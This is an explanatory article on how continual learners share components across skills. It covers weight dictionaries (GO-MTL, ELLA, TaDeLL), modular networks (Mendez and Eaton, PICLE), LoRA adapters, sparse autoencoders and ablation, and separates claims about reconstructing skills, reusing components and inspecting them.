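# Shared components of learned skills in continual learners, and what they reveal to an inspector

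## What does it mean for skills to share components?

A neural network that has learned several skills may keep them separate, or it may build them from shared components, which are parts of the trained network that more than one skill uses. Engineers who want a system to keep learning care about shared components because a new task that needs only existing components should be quick to learn. Researchers who inspect trained systems care because, if they could list the components and the skills that use each one, they might learn what the system relies on when it gives an answer.

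### Tasks, skills and forgetting

A task is a set of inputs with a measure of success, on which people train or test a system. A skill is what the system has learned that lets it succeed on a task or a family of tasks. *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (Mendez and Eaton, 2022) gives four tasks that will serve as a running example: count the cats in an image, locate the largest cat, locate the largest dog, and count the dogs. These tasks can be done by combining four smaller jobs: detecting cats, detecting dogs, finding the largest animal, and counting. Suppose a system has learned the first three tasks and, in doing so, has found a general method for each job. It can then count dogs by joining its dog detector to its counter, without any new part. Training doesn't guarantee that a network will find general methods, because it pushes the network towards right answers,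 and the network can reach those with a counter that works only on cats.

A multi-task learner gets the images for all four tasks at once, while a continual learner gets them one task at a time, usually without the earlier images. Both have much the same aim, which is to keep the average loss (L₁ + L₂ + … + L*t*)/*t* low after *t* tasks, where each L measures how badly the system does on one task. But the continual learner can usually compute only the newest term of that sum. Once the cat images are gone, a change that improves dog counting may ruin cat counting, and the learner can't detect this from the current data.

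Forgetting is the loss of performance on an earlier task caused by learning later ones. If the system counts cats correctly in 90% of images just after learning to, and in 40% after it has learned the other three tasks, its forgetting is 50 percentage points. A sharp decline of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting, and it is still a problem. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports the results of simply training a robot-control model on ten manipulation tasks in turn. The success rate fell by 32 points on one earlier task and from 100% to zero on another. The paper gives an average loss of 76.8 points, but that includes the tenth task, which had no later task to cause forgetting. The average over the nine earlier tasks is about 85 points.

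A skill's parts may remain even when its score falls. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes similar experiments with GR00T N1.5, a large NVIDIA model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Its forgetting score is the average drop in a task's success rate between the end of training on that task and the end of each later task, with 1 meaning total loss. The score was 0.752 when the model trained without any earlier data, and 0.004 when the researchers mixed in stored samples from earlier tasks, about a fifth of each task's data. They also found that a little retraining quickly restored lost skills, and took this as a sign that much of the underlying knowledge had survived. Fast relearning is indirect evidence, but it does help distinguish what a system still contains from what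 it can currently do.

Researchers partly choose where one task ends and the next begins. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, point out that locomotion, running and extending a leg are all defensible choices of task for the same behaviour. In their experiments, a small network learned to imitate another network whose weights moved slowly along a fixed path. Dividing the same path into more, shorter tasks changed the pattern of forgetting. The network did worse on stretches unlike the final one and better on stretches similar to it, even much earlier ones. The choice of tasks also affects what counts as sharing. A counter used for both cats and dogs is a shared component if counting cats and counting dogs are separate tasks, but only part of one skill if the researcher treats them as a single task, "count animals".

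### Where a component can live

A neural network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The network computes activations from each input on the way to an output. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives the inputs 3 and 4 produces the activation 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. The inputs and activation change from image to image, but the weights remain 2 and −1. A large model has billions of weights, mostly arranged in rectangular tables called matrices.

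A component can be a direction in the weights. Teaching a skill to an already trained network changes its weights, and subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a list of changes called a task vector. Suppose learning to count cats changes three weights by (2, 0, 4), and learning to count dogs changes them by (1, 3, 2). With the directions u = (1, 0, 2) and v = (0, 1, 0), the cat skill is 2u and the dog skill is u + 3v, so both contain u. The set of directions is called a dictionary. A skill's code lists how much of each direction it uses, here (2, 0) for cats and (1, 3) for dogs. A code is sparse if most of its numbers are zero, for example when a skill uses three directions out of a hundred. Some continual learners are designed to store their skills in such a dictionary.

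A component can also be a module, a self-contained piece of network with its own input and output, which the system can select and combine with others. The system could then count dogs by feeding the output of a dog-detecting module into a counting module. Mendez and Eaton write this as a chain of functions, each taking the previous one's output as its input. They note that any function can be split this way, so the substantive assumption is that one limited set of functions serves all the tasks. Builders of modular systems set the boundaries between modules in advance, but nobody does this for an ordinary network.

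The remaining place where skills can share components is the network's activations. A feature is a direction in the activations that is meant to stand for one property of the input or the computation, such as the presence of a dog. A feature often doesn't correspond to a single neuron, which is one unit with one activation. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a pattern spread over many neurons. "Dog" might be the pattern (0.6, −0.8) across two neurons, both of which also take part in other patterns. If the network uses that pattern both to count dogs and to locate the largest one, the feature is a shared component.

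Evidence that skills share a component in one of these places does not by itself show that they share one in another. For example, two skills may change the weights along the same direction but produce quite different activations because their inputs differ.

### Four tools

**Adapters.** LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common kind of adapter, leaves a weight matrix frozen and adds a change to it that is the product of two thin matrices. For example, multiplying the column (1, 2) by the row (3, 0, 1) gives a table with the rows (3, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 2). The table has rank one because every row is a multiple of the same row. Rank two allows mixtures of two rows, and so on. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method and found that a rank of one or two could be enough in GPT-3, a language model whose matrices were up to 12,288 numbers wide. A square matrix of that width holds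 about 151 million weights, while a rank-one change to it takes only 24,576 numbers. In one set-up, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Adapters also affect how much a model forgets. Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, taught four language tasks in turn to BERT-base, a small, older language model. Average forgetting was 19.9 points when training could change every weight and 0.6 points with LoRA. In additional runs, forgetting dropped markedly once more than about 95% of the weights were frozen, and training only the final classifier came close to LoRA's result. Pandey therefore credits the frozen network, which later tasks can use but cannot overwrite, more than the low-rank form of the change. However, LoRA may have forgotten less partly because it had learned less. Final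 average accuracy was 64.5% with full training and 59.5% with LoRA. Adding back the forgotten points gives an average accuracy just after each task of about 79% for full training and about 60% for LoRA.

**Principal directions** are the few directions that capture most of the variation in a collection. Suppose four skills change a pair of weights by (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8.1). Nearly all the difference between them lies along the direction (1, 2), so one number per skill, 1, 2, 3 or 4, rebuilds each pair almost exactly. The standard procedure, principal component analysis, subtracts the average and finds the direction of greatest variation, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on. A researcher keeps the first few directions, and their combinations form a subspace. A direction with little variation can still matter to the system's behaviour, since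 a tiny change in the right weights can have a large effect.

**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that people train on the activations of the one they want to study. Its encoder turns an activation z into a long code h, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from h as a weighted sum of learned directions. In the basic version that Shu and colleagues set out, training minimises

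‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h‖₁

where ẑ is the rebuilt activation, the left-hand term is the squared error, and ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in the code. Raising α gives sparser codes and worse rebuilding. For a picture in numbers, take the activation (3, 3) and a dictionary of four directions: (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The codes (3, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 0) both rebuild it perfectly, and the penalty favours the code with one active direction. The dictionary is deliberately larger than the number of neurons, to make room for properties in superposition.

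A sparse autoencoder learns directions that make sparse reconstruction easy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore calls them only "candidate feature directions". The glossary of *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) uses "feature" for the true but unknown property and "latent" for what the autoencoder has learned. Ideally the two coincide, but in practice they may not.

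**Ablation** means switching off a component, for instance by setting a feature's activation to zero or subtracting a direction from the weights, and then testing what the system can no longer do. If removing one component cuts accuracy at counting cats from 90% to 30% and at counting dogs from 88% to 35%, while accuracy at locating the largest animal stays at 85%, that suggests both counting skills share a counter. If every score collapsed, the result would be much less informative, because removing anything the whole network needs would have the same effect.

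### Reconstruction, reuse and inspection

People easily confuse three claims about shared components. The reconstruction claim is that skills can be rebuilt accurately from these components. For the cats and dogs, someone would test this by assembling each task's weights from one dictionary and four codes, then checking that the system counts and locates as well as before. The check should cover performance as well as the weights themselves, since a rebuilt matrix may be close to the original and still lack what the skill needed.

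The reuse claim is that the system itself uses the same components for different skills. Rebuilding the skills well from a set of components cannot settle this, because the person doing the rebuilding chose the components, perhaps long after training ended. Testing the claim requires intervening on the components, by ablation or a similar method, and checking whether several skills change together as expected if the claim is true.

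The inspection claim is that people can learn what the system relies on by studying its components. A fair test is whether they can then predict its behavior. If the dog detector actually responds to collars, someone who has studied the components should be able to predict that the system will miss dogs without collars. A plausible label such as "dog" would not be enough, and here it would be misleading.

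With photographs of faces, reconstruction can succeed while reuse and inspection fail. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers. Principal component analysis of many such pictures gives a set of patterns called eigenfaces, and a weighted sum of 100 to 150 of them is enough to represent most faces. A few of the strongest follow the lighting, but most are patches of light and dark spread over the whole face, and nobody could say what they stand for. A recognisable nose appears only when many patterns add up and partly cancel, so inspecting single patterns reveals very little. The camera did not use the patterns to take the pictures either. It recorded light pixel by pixel, and somebody calculated the patterns afterwards.

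Patterns that are easier to recognize would not support the reuse claim either. If the calculation may only add patterns and never subtract them, it can produce pieces that resemble eyes, noses and mouths, and these also approximate the faces fairly well. A person can name these parts, but the camera did not use them or the eigenfaces, so it would be wrong to infer that the camera looks for noses. A neural network, unlike a camera, may really have such parts, which is why the reuse claim needs its own evidence. A component can also be reused without an inspector being able to interpret it. Ablation might show that both counting skills depend on one direction in the weights while nobody knows what that direction does.

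## How can a learner store skills in a shared dictionary?

The most direct way to make skills share components is to design the learner so that they have to. The designer gives it a dictionary of weight directions, and it can describe a skill only by a code. In symbols,

θ(t) = L s(t)

where θ(t) is the list of weights for task *t*, L is the dictionary, a table with one direction in each column, and s(t) is the code. With *d* weights and *k* directions, L has *d* rows and *k* columns. Researchers worked this idea out between 2012 and 2017, mostly for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results.

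Suppose each task has three weights and the dictionary L holds two directions, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The codes (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) then give three tasks the weights (2, 0, 2), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). The third task shares a direction with each of the first two, which have no direction in common. Storing these tasks takes twelve numbers, six for L and six for the codes, whereas storing the weights directly takes nine. Each further task adds two numbers instead of three, so the dictionary starts to save space at the seventh task.

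Suppose a new task needs the weights (1, 0, 0). No code can produce them, because in every combination of these two directions the last weight is the sum of the other two. The closest match is (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), which has the code (2/3, −1/3). The error is (1/3, 1/3, −1/3), and its squared length is 1/3, a third of the target's. The learner can accept this error or change L, but changing L affects the tasks that already use it.

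### Learning all the tasks together

Kumar and Daumé (2012), in *Learning Task Grouping and Overlap in Multi-Task Learning*, introduced a multi-task learner called GO-MTL, which finds the dictionary and all the codes at once. It minimises

(total loss over all tasks) + μ‖S‖₁ + λ‖L‖²

where S is the table of all the codes, ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of its numbers, and ‖L‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in L.

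The penalty with μ makes the codes sparse, as the similar penalty does in a sparse autoencoder. For the new task above, suppose L stays fixed and the learner minimises the squared error in the weights plus μ‖s‖₁. With μ = 1, the best code is (1/4, 0). It uses only one direction, but it misses five eighths of the squared length instead of a third. The learner could shrink this penalty without changing the weights by multiplying L by ten and dividing every code by ten. The penalty with λ prevents that because it grows with the length of L's columns. Kumar and Daumé also wanted it to keep the weights small, so that the model would not fit chance patterns in the training examples.

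Finding the best L and S together is hard, but finding either one is manageable while the other stays fixed, so GO-MTL alternates between them. It first fits each task separately and takes the *k* strongest directions among the resulting weights as its initial L. It then solves for the codes in S, solves for L, and repeats until the solution barely changes. No small change would improve the final solution, though a better one may exist elsewhere.

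Some earlier methods assumed that all tasks were related, but sharing between unrelated tasks may make each of them worse. Others sorted tasks into separate groups, which prevents tasks in different groups from sharing anything. In GO-MTL, tasks whose codes are non-zero in the same positions form a group, and groups can share one or more directions. GO-MTL can also connect tasks with opposite weights, w and −w, by storing both as one direction with the codes 1 and −1. A method that groups tasks by distance would put these weights far apart.

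Kumar and Daumé tested GO-MTL on thirty artificial tasks built from a known dictionary of four directions. Ten tasks combined directions 1 and 2, ten combined 2 and 3, and ten combined 3 and 4. Each task had 20 inputs and only 15 training examples. GO-MTL's typical prediction error was 0.64, compared with 1.36 for separate learning, 0.79 for a method that put all the tasks in one subspace, and 0.80 for a method with separate groups. When GO-MTL was allowed a fifth direction, it left it unused. It recovered the codes of the outer groups well, but the codes of a few tasks in the middle group included noticeable amounts of directions not used to make them. An inspector can therefore find some false components in the codes even when a true dictionary exists and the model has exactly the right form.

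The gains on real data varied. In a survey, 190 people each rated 20 computers from 0 to 10, and predicting one person's ratings was one task. The error fell from 2.70 with separate learning to 1.76. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the error rate fell from 14.8% to 13.4%. The error in predicting exam scores at 139 London schools fell from 10.67 to 10.04, but this difference was not statistically significant.

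### When sharing saves data

Fifteen examples are too few to determine twenty weights. But if the learner already knows the dictionary and the task uses two of its directions, only two amounts remain to be found, along with which directions they belong to. The catch is that the learner has to find the dictionary from the same limited data. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2012), in *Sparse coding for multitask and transfer learning*, worked out when this pays off. They proved an upper limit on the excess error, meaning how much worse the learned system does on average than the best possible dictionary and codes of the same size. For T tasks with *m* examples each and K directions, and leaving out constants and a small term for unlucky samples, the limit is

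√(K/(mT)) + √(c ln K/m)

The left-hand term is the error from learning the dictionary. It shrinks quickly because examples from all T tasks help reduce it. The other term is the error from finding a task's code, which only that task's *m* examples help reduce. This term grows with ln K, which only doubles when the dictionary goes from 10 directions to 100. The number *c* is smaller when the inputs vary in more directions.

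On the same rough scale, learning a task alone from m examples gives an error of √(1/m), or about 0.32 with ten examples. With ten directions and 100 tasks, learning the dictionary adds an error of 0.1, so sharing can help. With five tasks it adds 0.45, and sharing has no advantage. Maurer and colleagues explain that when there are fewer tasks than directions, every task can have a direction to itself. Sharing also helps little when the inputs vary in only a few ways, because a few examples are then enough to learn the task alone.

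A shared dictionary can keep two equally large collections of unrelated tasks apart if it has room for both. The added error depends on the number of examples per task and hardly at all on K. Sparse codes are a poor choice when every task needs most of the dictionary. In simulations with ten true directions, the sparse method did worse than both GO-MTL and a method with one dense subspace once tasks used more than about 60% of the directions. Its results also worsened quickly when the learner had fewer directions than the true dictionary. Having too many did much less harm, and with four times the true number the sparse method still beat separate learning and the dense method.

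Maurer and colleagues proved a weaker result for new tasks. The dictionary's contribution to the error bound becomes K/√T, which more examples per task cannot reduce. If the early tasks are unrepresentative, a learner can know them perfectly and still have the wrong directions for the next one. The bound is useful only when T is much larger than K², so a dictionary of ten directions would need well over 100 tasks. They suspected that the true rate was √(K/T), which would require far fewer tasks.

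These limits don't show that real tasks share a dictionary, since they compare the learner with the best dictionary of a given size, which may itself fit the tasks badly. They also assume that the learner finds the exact minimum, which the alternating procedure in the paper's experiments could not guarantee.

### Adding one task at a time

GO-MTL needs the examples from every task whenever it updates the dictionary, so it cannot serve as a continual learner. Ruvolo and Eaton (2013), in *ELLA*, changed that. ELLA, the Efficient Lifelong Learning Algorithm, starts from almost the same objective, averaged over the T tasks so far:

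(1/T) Σ min over s(t) of [average loss on task *t* with weights L s(t) + μ‖s(t)‖₁] + λ‖L‖²

Minimising this directly would mean going back to all the old examples. It would also mean finding a new code for every old task each time the learner tried a different L. ELLA avoids both with the following steps.

1. **Fit the new task alone.** An ordinary method, such as linear regression, finds the best weights θ(t) from this task's examples without using the dictionary.

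2. **Approximate the loss around that fit.** Near its lowest point, a smooth loss has roughly the shape of a bowl. For any other weights θ, the extra loss is about (θ − θ(t))ᵀ H(t) (θ − θ(t)), where the table H(t) records how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. The approximation is exact for linear regression with squared error. The learner can now judge any new L on this task from θ(t) and H(t), without the examples.

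3. **Solve for the code.** With L fixed, ELLA chooses the s(t) that minimises the approximate extra loss of L s(t) plus μ‖s(t)‖₁. Before doing so it restarts any column that is all zeros, either at random or from one of the separate fits.

4. **Update L.** With all the codes fixed, ELLA finds the L that minimises the average of the approximate losses plus λ‖L‖². There is an exact formula for it, based on two running totals to which each task adds a term.

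5. **Keep the old codes.** ELLA recalculates a task's code only if more data for that task arrives. In that case it also refits the task on its old and new examples together, so a version that expects tasks to return has to store their examples.

The table H(t) makes the learner match a skill's performance rather than its weights. In the earlier example, suppose the last of the three inputs is always close to zero in the new task. An error in that input's weight then barely affects the predictions. A code near (1, 0) gives weights near (1, 0, 1), which are quite far from (1, 0, 0), but the predictions are still almost perfect.

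Suppose instead that the three inputs matter equally and both penalties are negligible. Updating L then reduces the missing part of the new task from 33% of its squared length to about 23%. The update also changes the weights of the task with code (2, 0) from (2, 0, 2) to about (2.10, 0.10, 1.90), although there is no new data for that task. This change makes the weights wrong, because (2, 0, 2) was correct. But with real tasks, the old weights are estimates from a few examples, so a change in L may improve them.

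That is mostly what Ruvolo and Eaton found. They measured accuracy on each task just after it was learned and again after all the tasks had been learned. Accuracy rose with few exceptions, and it rose most for the earliest tasks, which were learned when the dictionary was least developed. They also proved that the change in L from one task to the next shrinks in proportion to 1/T if the tasks are drawn independently from one fixed source. A learner that trains on animal photographs for a year and then on X-rays for a year doesn't meet that condition.

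The experiments covered detecting land mines from radar data in 29 regions, recognising three facial movements in seven people, predicting exam scores at the same London schools, and 100 artificial tasks built from six directions. The accuracies below are percentages of GO-MTL's score from learning all the tasks together, and the speed-up is for learning the whole set of tasks.

| Data | Tasks | ELLA | Separate learning | ELLA's speed-up over GO-MTL |
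|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land mines | 29 | 99.7% | 98.0% | 1,350 times |
| Facial movements | 21 | 99.4% | 97.3% | 1,828 times |
| Exam scores | 139 | 98.9% | 97.2% | 2,721 times |
| Artificial tasks | 100 | 97.7% | 92.9% | 5,026 times |

The speed-up is the clearest result. GO-MTL took about 37 minutes on the facial movements, and ELLA took little more than a second. When GO-MTL had to start again for each new task, ELLA was at least 38,400 times faster. If anything, the accuracy comparison put ELLA at a disadvantage, because Ruvolo and Eaton chose its settings from training data alone but gave the other methods the settings that did best on the test data.

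The evidence that sharing itself helped is weaker. On the three real data sets, ELLA beat separate learning by only about two points, and for the facial movements the standard deviations were between three and four points. The percentages can also make a weak system look good. GO-MTL itself scored 0.66 on the facial movements, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

The computation needed for an ELLA update does not grow with the number of past tasks, but it grows with k²d³, where *d* is the number of weights per task. Each task in the London schools data used 27 weights. For a small neural network with a million weights, d³ alone is 10¹⁸, so nobody could apply these exact steps to a whole network of that size.

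### Controllers and task descriptions

In reinforcement learning, a system uses trial and error to learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each situation, from rewards. *Online Multi-Task Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (Bou Ammar, Eaton and colleagues, 2014) adapted ELLA to this setting by replacing the average loss with the negative of the expected reward. The resulting method, PG-ELLA, first improves a policy for the new task alone, using a standard technique that adjusts the policy's weights to raise the reward. It then approximates the objective around that policy, solves for a code and updates L as before. The tasks must have the same kinds of situation and action but can differ in their physics, such as the length of a pole that a robot has to balance.

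Bou Ammar and colleagues tested PG-ELLA on four simulated systems, including a four-rotor drone, and reported that it beat ordinary policy learning at the start and end of training. The evidence from a physical robot is much weaker. Lee (2015), in *Robotic Search & Rescue via Online Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, used PG-ELLA on a small wheeled robot that had to find an object, treating each of five levels of ground friction as a separate task. Lee made demonstration videos but ran out of time to fully analyze how well the method worked.

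ELLA and PG-ELLA both need data from a task before they can find its code. Isele, Rostami and Eaton (2017), in *Using Task Descriptions in Lifelong Machine Learning for Improved Performance and Zero-Shot Transfer*, removed this requirement by giving the learner a description of each task as a list of numbers, such as the mass and length of a pole. Their method, TaDeLL, learns a second dictionary D for the descriptions and requires both dictionaries to use the same code:

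weights = L s(t)  and  description = D s(t)

For a new task, the learner finds the code that best rebuilds the task's description from D, then applies that code to L. Suppose D has the columns (3, 0) and (1, 2), and L is the dictionary from the earlier example. A task with the description (5, 4) has the code (1, 2), because (3, 0) + 2 × (1, 2) = (5, 4). Applying the same code to L gives the weights (1, 2, 3) without any training examples from the task.

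Isele and colleagues tested this on 200 simulated robot arms with eight joints each. For each arm, the task was to predict the position of its tip from its joint angles, using ten training examples. Each arm's description listed its 24 measurements. The researchers then predicted the weights for 200 new arms from their descriptions alone. The average squared error was 0.159, compared with 0.70 for models trained separately on ten examples from each new arm. On simulated control problems, a policy predicted from a description also gave a better starting point than a short period of ordinary training.

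The choice of description made a large difference. For the robot arms, the twist of the joints was more useful than their lengths or offsets. Isele and colleagues left open what makes a good description in general. In one artificial test, the description was the list of true weights that defined the task, so the 93% accuracy on new tasks is little evidence of how well a learner would do with the descriptions people normally have.

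In the same test, Isele and colleagues drew each task's eight weights at random, so the tasks had no small set of directions in common. ELLA still reached 81.4% accuracy without the descriptions, compared with 75.5% for separate learning. Isele and colleagues did not explain the gain. The dictionary and its penalties may steady the estimates when each task has only ten examples, whether or not the tasks share anything. Better performance with a shared dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the tasks have shared parts.

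### Why adding weights works in linear models but not in deep networks

A linear model's output is each input times its weight, added up. Give the input (1, 2, 1) to a model with the weights (1, 0, 1) and the output is 2. With the weights (0, 1, 1) it is 3. Adding the two sets of weights gives (1, 1, 2), and the output is 5, the sum of the separate outputs. This works for any input and any code:

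(L s) · x = s₁(l₁ · x) + s₂(l₂ · x) + …

where l₁ and l₂ are the columns of L. For a classifier that answers yes or no, it works for the score that the model calculates before turning it into a probability.

Each column is therefore a small predictor, and a skill is a weighted sum of these predictors. The reuse claim is true by design, because if someone alters one column, the output of every skill that uses it changes by an amount that can be calculated exactly from the code. The inspection claim doesn't follow, partly because several dictionaries may fit the same tasks equally well. Maurer and colleagues published pictures of ten directions that their method learned from images of digits, but did not test whether a person could use the pictures to predict the system's mistakes.

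In a deep network, each layer's output is the next layer's input, so adding two skills' weights can give a different result from adding their outputs. The smallest example is a network that multiplies the input *x* by a weight *a* and the result by a weight *b*. Suppose one skill has *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 and outputs 2x, while another has *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 and outputs 3x. Their outputs add up to 5x, but adding their weights gives *a* = 4 and *b* = 3, and an output of 12x. The extra 7x comes from multiplying each skill's *a* by the other's *b*.

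Most deep networks have units that output zero whenever the weighted sum of their inputs is negative, so adding two units' weights doesn't add their outputs. For the input 3, a unit with a weight of 1 outputs 3 and a unit with a weight of −1 outputs 0, for a total of 3. A unit with the summed weight, 0, outputs 0. Another difficulty is that swapping two units, along with their connections, reorders the list of weights without changing what the network does. Two networks trained separately can therefore have the same skill and very different lists of weights, so ELLA's first step, fitting each task alone, would produce lists that don't line up.

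The effects of skills nearly add up when each skill is a small change to the same network. If the two-layer example starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, a skill that adds 0.01 to *a* and 0.02 to *b* raises the output by 0.0302x, and one that adds 0.03 to *a* and 0.01 to *b* raises it by 0.0403x. These increases sum to 0.0705x, while making all the changes at once raises the output by 0.0712x, so the sum is off by about 1%. The error grows with the size of the changes, so whether skills in a large network add up like this depends on how far training has moved its weights. Dictionaries of adapters, which store skills as changes to one frozen model, rely on those changes being small enough.

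## Can the shared components be separate modules?

In a deep network, a designer can avoid the problem of adding weights by sharing whole modules, such as the dog detector and the counter. The code for a skill then has to specify which modules the skill uses and in what order.

Suppose one module doubles a number and another adds 3. Starting from 5, doubling first gives 13 and adding first gives 16. Because order matters, a small library can express many skills. Ten modules can form 10,000 different chains of four, with repeats allowed. In their survey, Mendez and Eaton make a similar point in favour of modules for continual learning, and add that a new task need only change the modules it uses. But the count of 10,000 skills applies only in the best case, where every task is a chain of the same ten functions.

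### Choosing a combination before changing the modules

*Lifelong Learning of Compositional Structures* (Mendez and Eaton, 2020) describes continual learners that have to learn both the modules and how to combine them. In the main version, each module is one layer of a network. At each depth, the system runs every module on the same input and takes a weighted sum of the outputs, with weights that add up to one. With four modules and four depths, a skill's code is a table of 16 weights.

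In the example with numbers, putting all the weight on doubling at the first depth and on adding 3 at the second turns 5 into 13. Splitting the weight evenly at the first depth instead gives half of 10 plus half of 8, which is 9, and adding 3 at the second depth makes 12. Blending lets training shift gradually from one order to another. It also means a finished skill may use a little of every module at every depth.

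The learner starts by training on four tasks together, with a fixed random arrangement that uses every module. For each later task it freezes the modules and learns only the code, for 99 passes through the data. It then freezes the code and updates the modules for a single pass. It waits to update the modules because it makes large errors at the start of a new task, and correcting them by changing shared modules could ruin older skills. For the module update, Mendez and Eaton tried ignoring the old tasks, penalising changes to weights that mattered for those tasks, and mixing in 32 stored examples from each old task.

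Sometimes the existing modules aren't enough for a new task, so in a second version the learner trains one extra module with each new task. It alternates between updates with and without the extra module so that the other modules can still work if that module is removed. The learner keeps the extra module only if accuracy on held-out examples rises by at least 5% of its previous value, for example from 80% to 84%.

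The table shows average accuracy after the last task, with stored examples protecting the old skills. The photographs come from CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour images. The mixed sequence combines pairs of digits, pairs of clothing items and species of birds.

| Learner | Digit pairs (10 tasks) | Photographs (20 tasks) | Alphabets (50 tasks) | Mixed (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code first, can add modules | 97.6% | 77.6% | 71.7% | 86.5% |
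| Code first, four modules | 96.5% | 58.7% | 71.2% | 82.1% |
| Code and modules at once | 94.2% | 65.8% | 70.7% | 72.8% |
| One network for all tasks | 91.2% | 51.6% | 43.2% | 47.4% |

Modules helped most when the tasks were most varied. On the bird tasks in the mixed sequence, each with ten species, the single network scored 7.1%, worse than guessing, while the best modular learner scored 74.2%. Learning the code first made the largest difference when nothing else protected the old skills. On the digit pairs, without other protection, the four-module learner that learned the code first kept an accuracy of 96.5%, compared with 67.4% for the learner that changed the code and modules at once. Part of this gain probably comes from changing the shared weights in only one pass out of a hundred, much as LoRA reduced forgetting in BERT-base by leaving most of the model frozen.

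This stability can hurt performance, as it did on the photographs. Four modules were too few, and the learner that waited did worse than the one that didn't. It did much better when it could add modules, but it finished with about 19 for 20 tasks, far more per task than ten modules for 10,000 tasks.

Another version used a small network to choose the weights separately for each image. It reached 77.2% on the photographs even when the modules stayed frozen after the first four tasks. But each task had its own small network, with the same design as the main one, so the new skills may have been stored largely in those networks rather than in the shared modules.

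Mendez and Eaton also tested linear models on the three real data sets from the ELLA experiments. With stored examples, one model for all 139 London schools predicted exam scores slightly better than a shared dictionary did, with an error of 10.34 against 10.65. The two performed almost equally on the land mine data. They concluded that the tasks in these two sets are so alike that a single model can capture them. Good results on these sets are therefore weak evidence about whether a learner benefits from choosing different parts for different tasks. The dictionary was clearly better only on the facial movement data, scoring 79.0% against 66.4%.

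### What the modules do

To test whether tasks shared modules, Mendez and Eaton removed one module at a time and counted the tasks whose accuracy fell by more than 5% of its value. In the alphabet experiment with four modules, removing the most widely used one harmed about 46 of the 50 tasks, and removing the least used harmed about 11. In the photograph experiment with added modules, 15 modules appeared in every run. Eight of these were private to the task they were added for, since removing any one of them harmed only about one task.

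A drop in accuracy shows that a task depends on a module, but not that the module does the same job in every task, since removing one layer disturbs all the layers after it. Mendez and Eaton therefore set up a case where they could see a module's effect. Each of ten tasks was to draw a particular handwritten 4 by predicting the brightness of every pixel from its position. For the last two tasks, they turned the weight on one module up or down and watched the drawing change. One module made the strokes thinner in both drawings. Another shortened the left side of the digit and lengthened the right. When the learner had trained code and modules at once, Mendez and Eaton found no consistent effects.

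This is better evidence of reusable functions than the removal test, but the experiment is small. It covers two drawings of the same digit, which the researchers judged by eye. The other two modules also overlapped, since both changed how sharp the drawing was and one rotated it as well. Mendez and Eaton acknowledged they had no proper measure of how far a learned system consists of reusable parts.

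One test used tasks with known parts. It had 48 kinds of object, one for every combination of three shapes, four colours and four positions. The learner that could add modules reached 91.8% accuracy, and the single network reached 89.8%. That gap is small for tasks designed to share parts, and accuracy does not show whether any module had come to handle colour or shape.

### Searching a growing library

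Blending all the modules at every depth takes a lot of compute as a library grows. The alternative is to pick one module for each layer, but then the learner has to search for a good combination. With eight layers and six options for each, there are about 1.7 million combinations, and testing one properly means training any new modules it contains.

*A Probabilistic Framework for Modular Continual Learning* (Valkov, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) introduced PICLE, a method that estimates how good a combination of modules will be without training it. The learner keeps every old module frozen in a library. For each new problem it trains a network from scratch, in case nothing in the library helps, and then runs two searches.

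One search looks for old modules to use in the early layers, which helps when the new inputs resemble earlier ones. The learner stores a compact statistical summary of the inputs each module received during its own training. It then passes the new data through the candidate modules and chooses among them one layer at a time. It favors modules whose current inputs resemble their training inputs, and also gives some weight to how accurate they were on their original problem. It trains one network with one old module, one with two, and so on, so with eight layers it trains eight networks, however large the library is.

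The other search combines reused late layers with new early ones. This suits a problem with unfamiliar inputs but a familiar final step, such as comparing two quantities after reading them from a new kind of image. The new early layers don't exist yet, so the learner can't check the inputs they would give a module. Instead, it feeds the same stored activations into two sets of late layers, and if the outputs are similar, it predicts that the two sets will perform similarly on the new problem. After training a few candidates, it uses their scores to predict those of the rest and choose which to try next. It considers only late layers that already worked together in an earlier solution. This search also has a fixed limit on the number of networks it trains.

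Valkov and colleagues tested PICLE on problems with pairs of images, such as deciding whether both show a number below 5. In the most revealing sequence, the last problem had very few examples and combined a kind of image seen in one earlier problem with a pattern seen in another. PICLE beat a network trained from scratch by 46 points on that problem. The best rival method, which could not combine modules from two different solutions, gained 11 points. This is good evidence of recombination, because PICLE succeeded by combining parts it had learned separately. However, the researchers built every problem from an image step and a pattern step, so the problems were already divided into parts that separate modules could learn.

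On a sequence of 100 more ordinary image problems, average accuracy was 69.7% with PICLE, 65.6% with that rival and 55.0% with separate networks. None of these methods forgot anything, because frozen modules cannot change. For the same reason, old skills could not improve, whereas with ELLA they mostly had. When the first problem returned with more data at the end of a sequence, none of the modular methods could use the new data to improve what they had learned earlier.

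### Learning which tasks share adapters

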